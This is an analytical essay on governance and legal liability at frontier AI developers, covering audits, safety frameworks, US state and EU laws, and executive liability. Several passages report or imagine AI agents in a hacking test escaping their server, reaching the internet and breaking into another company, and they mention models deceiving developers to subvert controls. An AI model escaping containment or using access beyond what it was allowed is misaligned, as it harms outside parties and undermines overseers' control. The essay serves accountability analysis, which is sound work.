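Neither a risk team nor an audit unit changes what the risk owners want. An executive who earns more for launching on time will still want to do so. A company might therefore tie part of her pay to following safety rules, though much would depend on how the pay scheme is designed.

Suppose a division head gets $500,000 for an on-time release, and another $100,000 unless internal audit finds that her division skipped a required test. The auditors have a 25 per cent chance of finding a skipped test. If she delays the release to finish the test, she gets $100,000. If she skips it, she gets an average of $575,000. The company could cancel both bonuses when the auditors find a skipped test, but she would still average $450,000 by skipping it. Under that rule, the auditors would have to catch more than five in six skipped tests before she earned more by delaying.

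A cheaper solution is to pay the on-time bonus even when a required test delays the release. She would then get $600,000 for waiting and an average of $575,000 for skipping the test, so even the small safety bonus gives her a reason to wait. Removing the penalty for delay is therefore more effective than raising the penalty for a breach. Someone else, such as the risk team, would have to confirm that the test caused the delay, or she could blame every late release on testing.

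Basing her bonus on how many breaches her staff report would be a mistake, because she would lose money whenever someone came forward and could easily make reporting unpleasant for them. In terms of the disclosure inequality, this makes reporting worse for staff without making concealment any riskier. It would be safer to use measures that don't depend on confessions, such as the share of required tests completed before release, or how long her division takes to fix problems auditors find.

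For more junior staff, promotion may matter more than bonuses. If promotion panels ask only what people have launched, an on-call employee who pauses a test for what turns out to be a false alarm gets no credit for it and has a reason to let the next test continue. The panels could also ask about work that candidates stopped or delayed, and judge those decisions on what the candidates knew at the time.

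### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may show compliance by following the Act's Code of Practice or by other methods. It adds that the European Commission can take enforcement action, such as requesting information or recalling a model, from 2 August 2026.

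The Code's chapter on safety and security covers models that pose systemic risks. Signatories must create, implement and update a safety framework, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The chapter also covers who is responsible for managing risk. A sample framework by METR (2025), which follows the Code, has three headings on this: defining responsibilities, allocating appropriate resources, and promoting a healthy risk culture.

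The three lines model is also meant to define responsibilities. The heading on resources covers a problem that may not show on an organisation chart. A company could create all three lines and then give the risk team two people and no access to test results.

The measure on culture is more unusual. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the Code's examples: leaders should set the tone, staff should have the incentives and independence to assess risks without bias and avoid taking excessive ones, and companies should have internal reporting channels that people use and that managers respond to appropriately.

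Regulators will find some of this hard to enforce. They can check whether a reporting channel exists and how quickly managers reply, but an unused channel could mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that staff are afraid to use it. Regulators could require regular safety climate surveys, which would help to tell the two apart.

### OpenAI and Anthropic against the model

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a risk team is its Safety Advisory Group. If a required test were missing, the group should notice when it reviewed the results. But its members depend on OpenAI's leaders for their seats, so they might hesitate to keep objecting. The board could reverse the release, but only if it learned about the missing test.

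Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides on releases jointly with the chief executive, which is more authority than a risk team normally has. But an officer who had approved a release without a required test would be badly placed to investigate it. The board should hear of a reported breach in its quarterly update, but by then the breach could be almost three months old.

Anthropic's periodic outside review covers some of what an internal audit would, but a permanent audit team would know the company better and could follow up between reviews. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further removed from daily decisions, and using its power to choose directors would be a slow way to respond to a single missing test.

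Schuett argues that internal audit could also receive reports from whistleblowers, who would have more reason to trust a unit that doesn't answer to management. Such a unit might have helped the two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, because it could have taken their warning to the board without the executives' agreement. Schuett also discusses OpenAI's 2023 crisis, when directors who reportedly believed Altman had withheld information dismissed him and later had to resign. He admits it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything.

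The audit team could become too friendly with management. Schuett lists this among the main limits of internal audit, and people in other industries often complain that auditors side with managers or intervene too late. The risk would be lower if the board appointed and dismissed the head of audit and set the team's budget, but some risk would remain because auditors still need the cooperation of colleagues they see every day.

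### Grades for twelve published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria in four areas to compare the frameworks of 12 developers with established risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a percentage score, supporting quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score, and a suggestion for improvement.

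Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
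| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, which is hard to excuse. Appointing a risk officer requires no new science, whereas a company might reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to measure some of its models' risks. Only Anthropic described a risk officer's role in detail, scoring 75 per cent on that criterion, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for involving internal audit.

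These grades are for published commitments, not behaviour. A company could earn credit for an audit team it ignores, or miss out because it never mentioned the team it has. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they looked for the presence of commitments rather than their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. Siméon Campos, a co-author, also helped to develop the benchmark, so people with a different idea of good risk management might produce different scores. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score of 34 per cent applies to rules no longer in force.

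The low scores still matter for accountability. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it isn't clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. If a company says it "may" pause, nobody can show that it broke a commitment by continuing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own practices than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

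### What outside auditors would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors regularly check developers' safety and security claims, and compare their practices with regulations, industry standards and the developers' own policies. The auditors would examine the whole organisation, including models used only internally. Depending on the audit, they could inspect the inside of models, training processes, and records of governance and computing power allocation, and interview staff.

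The last two would have been particularly useful at OpenAI, where the outside researchers' agreed questions did not cover who approved restarting the hacking tests. Before anything went wrong, an auditor with these powers could have asked who had the authority to restart a test and what they had to check first.

Since audits vary in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

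| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
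| 3 | More again, taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

A level 1 auditor could easily miss the skipped test if the company said it was complete. A level 2 auditor would be more likely to catch it, because much of the purpose of the extra access is to check the company's claims against its records. But a company determined to deceive its auditors might succeed even at level 2.

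*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 safety measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 62 and 87 per cent agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective. These figures reflect opinion, and the audits in the new proposal would cover much more than a single release.

The hardest problem is keeping the auditors independent. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and a waiting period for people who move from auditing to the industry or back. A separate non-profit body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of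 paying auditors but don't settle on one in their main recommendations.

Every developer could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors. This would also ease METR's worry about losing future invitations, since an assigned auditor would not need one.

Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if audits became standard. That is a good reason to let someone else accredit the auditors, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. Brundage and colleagues also worry about box-ticking. They recommend that auditors choose their own methods, and that audit conclusions lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. An audit of OpenAI's test environment in June 2026, for example, should have lapsed when responders found an intruder in it on 5 July.

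### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
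2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the external auditor.

This is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. Whether the internal team amounts to internal audit depends on who appoints it and sets its budget. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the team is expected to make sure problems are addressed, but if it designs the repairs itself, it will later have to judge its own work.

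The companies and the government agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any agreed standards to audit against. That could be useful if they help make the standards stricter, but a company could also choose an auditor it expects to accept weak ones. The promise about boards is less firm, since companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January.

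The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says that the commitments don't seem to go much further than frontier developers had already promised. The accord may make more difference to companies that had promised less. The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards, which might let them cooperate on safety with less fear of antitrust law.

According to Mondaq, the accord contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to check compliance, though it allows that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". In Bovens's terms, the only forum it creates is the board committee. The committee can question executives about a missed test, and the full board can dismiss them. If the committee never meets, or the directors themselves approved a rushed timetable, nobody else has the power under the accord to demand an explanation.

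## Legal liability of companies, directors and managers

Unlike the White House accord, laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union let public authorities punish AI developers, but the penalties fall almost entirely on companies. The rules that can make a director or manager personally liable are older and come from company law, food safety and banking.

### Four laws for AI developers

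The three state laws share much of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) all place their main duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and make no materially false statements about its compliance.

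The EU's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models. Those whose models pose systemic risks must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission. *Article 101* of the Act, which the Commission publishes online, sets the limits on fines. Illinois is phasing in its frontier AI safety law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

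| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Who bears it | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
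| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
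| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

In the states, smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalties in the table apply only to large ones.

The reporting periods also start at different times. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, whereas the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can begin once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer, so the period could begin when an on-call engineer learns of the incident, even if the engineer tells nobody. The EU requires reports "without undue delay", for which its Code of Practice sets deadlines of two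 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

All three states define a reportable incident narrowly. It must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and seems to have done far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the deception category could apply. That category excludes tests designed to elicit deception, and it is debatable whether a test of hacking ability counts as one. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the attack.

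### Whether these laws punish individuals

None of the four laws fines an executive because her company broke its safety framework. New York and Illinois come closest, with a penalty of $1,000 a day for any "person", defined to include individuals, who operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement covers the developer's owners, offices and contacts, and the duty to file it belongs to the company. An annotated copy of the European Union's *Article 101* shows that the EU's definition of a provider includes "a natural or legal person", so an individual could be fined as a provider, but not merely for working for one.

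Illinois does the most to identify who is responsible. From 2028, auditors must assess whether a developer has designated senior staff to implement its controls and given them enough authority to do so. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify its results, but the Act does not require a similar signature from an executive.

New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. A developer could use this to shift blame to a contractor that left a connection open, or to its own on-call engineer. The attorney general needn't accept the argument, and it would be a weak defence to a charge of breaking the framework, because that charge doesn't depend on harm.

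Victims can't enforce these laws either. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, and that only California's attorney general can seek penalties under that state's law, although employees there can sue over retaliation. A company hacked by a developer's agents would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence.

No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under any of the four laws by early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and the Commission had gained the power to fine providers only four months earlier. California's SB 53 had been in force for nearly a year, but the best-known allegation under it, about GPT-5.3-Codex, had led to no announced finding.

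In its lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, California makes two claims under laws that are older and broader than SB 53. These laws let a judge order OpenAI to change its practices, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The lawsuit's 100 unnamed defendants could include executives, but California lawyers routinely add unnamed defendants as placeholders, so their inclusion is little evidence that the state plans to sue any executives. Other states have so far mostly asked questions, as in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

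### A fine worth 26 minutes of revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, as Sherwood News reported. The maximum fine for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million, or 0.005 per cent of that. If finishing a required test delayed a release by one day and cost the company 2 per cent of that day's revenue, it would lose about $1.1 million. Skipping the test and paying the fine would be cheaper, even if the state were certain to find out.

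The EU's limit of 3 per cent would be $600 million on the same revenue, or 600 times as much. OpenAI's actual turnover for 2025 was probably lower, because annualised revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, but its revenue has grown since. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, whereas the states can fine a developer for breaking its framework without proving either.

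California's legislators cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million before passing the bill. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Even $10 million would be 0.05 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue. A fixed sum large enough to hurt OpenAI might bankrupt a developer with revenue just above $500 million, which is a good reason to set fines as a percentage of revenue.

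These fines are too small to change a launch decision by themselves, even though courts could count many violations in one incident and a company found to have broken its own safety rules might lose customers. It therefore matters whether the people who make the decision can be personally liable.

### Directors and the duty of oversight

An invented case helps to compare the three existing routes to personal liability. An AI company's agents take over an internal server during a hacking test, and staff stop the test. Two days later, the head of research receives a one-page summary that describes how engineers have repaired the server but omits that on-call staff had seen the agents reach the internet a week earlier. She approves a restart, and the agents break into another company. This resembles OpenAI's restart in July 2026, though nobody has published what the person who approved it had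 read.

The first route is a lawsuit by shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have held since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must oversee their company's compliance with the law. The state's Supreme Court confirmed the test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A shareholder, suing on the company's behalf, has to prove one of two things:

- The directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system that would bring important compliance problems to the board.
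- They had such a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings.

Both amount to bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness, so most of these cases fail early.

The litigation over Boeing's 737 MAX was an exception. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed the claim against the directors to proceed, both on the allegation that they had failed to set up a system for overseeing safety and on the allegation that they had ignored the first crash as a warning. It dismissed the claim against Boeing's officers. The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.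 Their insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families.

In the invented case, one incomplete summary would not make the directors liable if incidents were normally reported to them. If the company tested dangerous models without any regular way for the board to hear about escapes, the claim would be much more like the one against Boeing. SB 53 makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know, because a large developer must share staff's anonymous safety reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. Directors who had read about the agents' earlier escape in one of these reports and asked nothing would struggle to defend themselves.

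The head of research could be a defendant too, since the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 McDonald's case that officers have a similar duty within their own areas. But she would very probably win, because she didn't know about the earlier escape and so could not have consciously ignored it. Her position would be worse if the summary had said the cause was "still under investigation" and she had chosen not to ask.

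SB 53 may affect directors more through this duty than through its fines. *Caremark* claims usually concern lawbreaking, and courts are reluctant to apply the duty to business risks that turned out badly. Before 2026, an AI developer that broke its own framework was generally violating only a voluntary policy, but a large developer that does so now also breaks California law. This gives shareholders grounds to sue, though those who profit from fast releases may not want to.

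### Executives with the power to prevent an offence

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is much harsher, because it can hold an executive criminally liable for a violation she didn't know about. American courts developed it for laws that protect the public from dangers such as contaminated food. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 after inspectors found rodents in a company warehouse. He said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted, but the Court held that the law required him to seek out and prevent violations.

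Prosecutors have to show three things:

1. The company committed an offence under a public-welfare law that doesn't require knowledge or intent.
2. The executive's position gave her the responsibility and authority to prevent the offence or correct it promptly.
3. She failed to do so.

The accused executive has a defence if she was powerless to prevent the offence. Penalties can include prison. In 2016 a US federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that the executives knew the eggs were contaminated.

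The head of research meets the second and third conditions, because the test would not have restarted without her approval. The omission from the summary would not be a defence, though a judge might consider it in sentencing. But the first condition fails, because the four AI laws impose fines on companies without making the breach a crime, and the main federal hacking offences require intentional or knowing conduct. The doctrine would apply to her only if legislators created a new offence, such as running a hacking test without adequate isolation.

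This would be unfair if she had asked every sensible question and her staff had lied to her, because a defence of having been powerless is much narrower than one of having been careful. Supporters can reply that she chose a well-paid job with control over a dangerous activity, whereas the company whose computers the agents entered had no choice. That justifies requiring more care from her than from other people, but not giving her a criminal record if she took that care.

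### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

The UK's Senior Managers Regime comes closer to asking whether she was careful. It began with banks in 2016, in response to the financial crisis, and now covers most financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, so regulators know before anything goes wrong who is in charge of what. They can fine or ban a manager if they establish that:

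1. the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
2. the manager was responsible for the activity in which it did so; and
3. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have been expected to take to prevent it.

Parliament's original law required managers to prove they had taken reasonable steps, but in May 2016, about two months after the regime began, a new Act put the burden of proof on the regulators.

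Carlos Abarca, one of the few managers whom regulators have fined, faced a problem rather like the one in the invented case. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, when it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018. Many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had relied too much on the main IT supplier's assurances that it was ready, and had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB was supervising the supplier adequately.

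If a similar regime covered AI developers, and the restart had broken one of its rules, the case would depend on how the head of research responded to the summary. The summary described a serious compromise, and she could have asked the on-call team in one message whether anyone had seen the agents misbehave before, so approving the restart without asking looks unreasonable. If she had asked, and the team had wrongly told her that nobody had, she would probably have a good defence. Regulators would then need to find out whether the team's managers had given it the records and time to answer properly.

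This approach fits Thompson's argument that executives can be responsible for what they should have known. It also distinguishes failing to pass on a warning from failing to ask about one, which a single fine on the company would not do.

### Proposals for AI developers

Legislators have tried to bring personal liability into AI law at least twice. In California, an April 2024 draft of State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required each developer to certify its compliance every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign "under penalty of perjury", according to the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Wiener removed the perjury penalty that August after industry criticism. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic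 Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a less strict successor to SB 1047.

The signature would have made a named executive check the company's compliance once a year. It would have done little about the restart, because perjury requires a knowingly false statement, and the head of research believed what she had read.

Canada's government proposed a tougher law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in 2022. Individuals could have faced up to five years in prison for making an AI system available if they knew it was likely to cause serious harm, or were reckless about that risk, and the harm followed. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. It would not have covered the invented case either, because the head of research restarted an internal test and released nothing.

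Britain already imposes a narrow form of personal liability on managers at some technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a platform to name a senior manager responsible for answering a request for information. The manager commits an offence if the company fails to comply and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent the failure. An AI law could easily copy this rule. It might have got Bonta fuller answers to his subpoena, though it would not directly make tests safer.

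New York might be able to require executives of AI developers to personally certify compliance without passing a new law. The office that will administer the RAISE Act belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires each financial firm's highest-ranking executive and head of information security to sign a yearly statement on whether the firm complied with the department's cybersecurity rules. The Act lets the office make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. A developer would probably argue that these powers don't include requiring personal certification, and a court might agree.

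### What personal liability would change

Personal liability could deter executives where company fines don't. A penalty of £81,620 is trivial to a bank but not to most individuals, and a ban from the industry would be worse. Personal liability works only if managers bear the penalty themselves. Britain's financial regulators forbid firms from paying their managers' fines, but insurers paid on behalf of Boeing's directors.

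The law's treatment of ignorance also matters a great deal. If an executive is liable only for warnings she knew about, as under the second part of *Caremark*, an incomplete summary protects her. She then has no legal reason to ask for a fuller one, and her staff may learn that she prefers not to know. A duty to take reasonable steps removes that advantage, because failing to ask can itself breach the duty.

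Naming a responsible person in advance should also make it clearer who answers for a decision. The public still doesn't know who approved OpenAI's July restart, but under a senior managers regime, a regulator would know from the start which manager was responsible. A company could still give the duty to a head of safety who couldn't stop a test or hire anyone, and who would then be a scapegoat for the executive who controlled the timetable and the budget. The duty should therefore belong to whoever can approve a restart, even if that person would rather delegate it.

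A duty placed on the wrong person would also put people off safety jobs. A capable researcher has little reason to take a job that could end her career over a test she advised against and could not stop. If liability falls instead on the executive with authority over the test, she is much safer. She can also cite that liability when she argues against a test, and the executive has a personal reason to listen. Some good executives might still refuse to run dangerous tests. That would be a loss if careless people replaced them, but it could also mean the tests weren't safe enough to run.

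Defensive record-keeping is harder to prevent. After the first fine, the one-page summary might grow to 80 pages so that staff could prove they had mentioned everything and the executive could prove she had received it. The earlier escape would be on page 63, where she would be about as likely to miss it as before. Staff might also ask lawyers to run every incident review so that legal privilege covered the most revealing parts. Regulators could discourage overlong summaries by judging an executive on the questions she asked rather than the size of her file, and by treating a short, accurate warning as better evidence of care than a long report.

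Liability for executives can also discourage reporting. An executive who discovers that she restarted a test too early has less reason to tell the regulator if the admission could end her career. The law should therefore treat prompt disclosure more leniently than concealment, as it should for line staff. Prompt reporting would be especially valuable in this case because the agents might still be inside someone else's computers.
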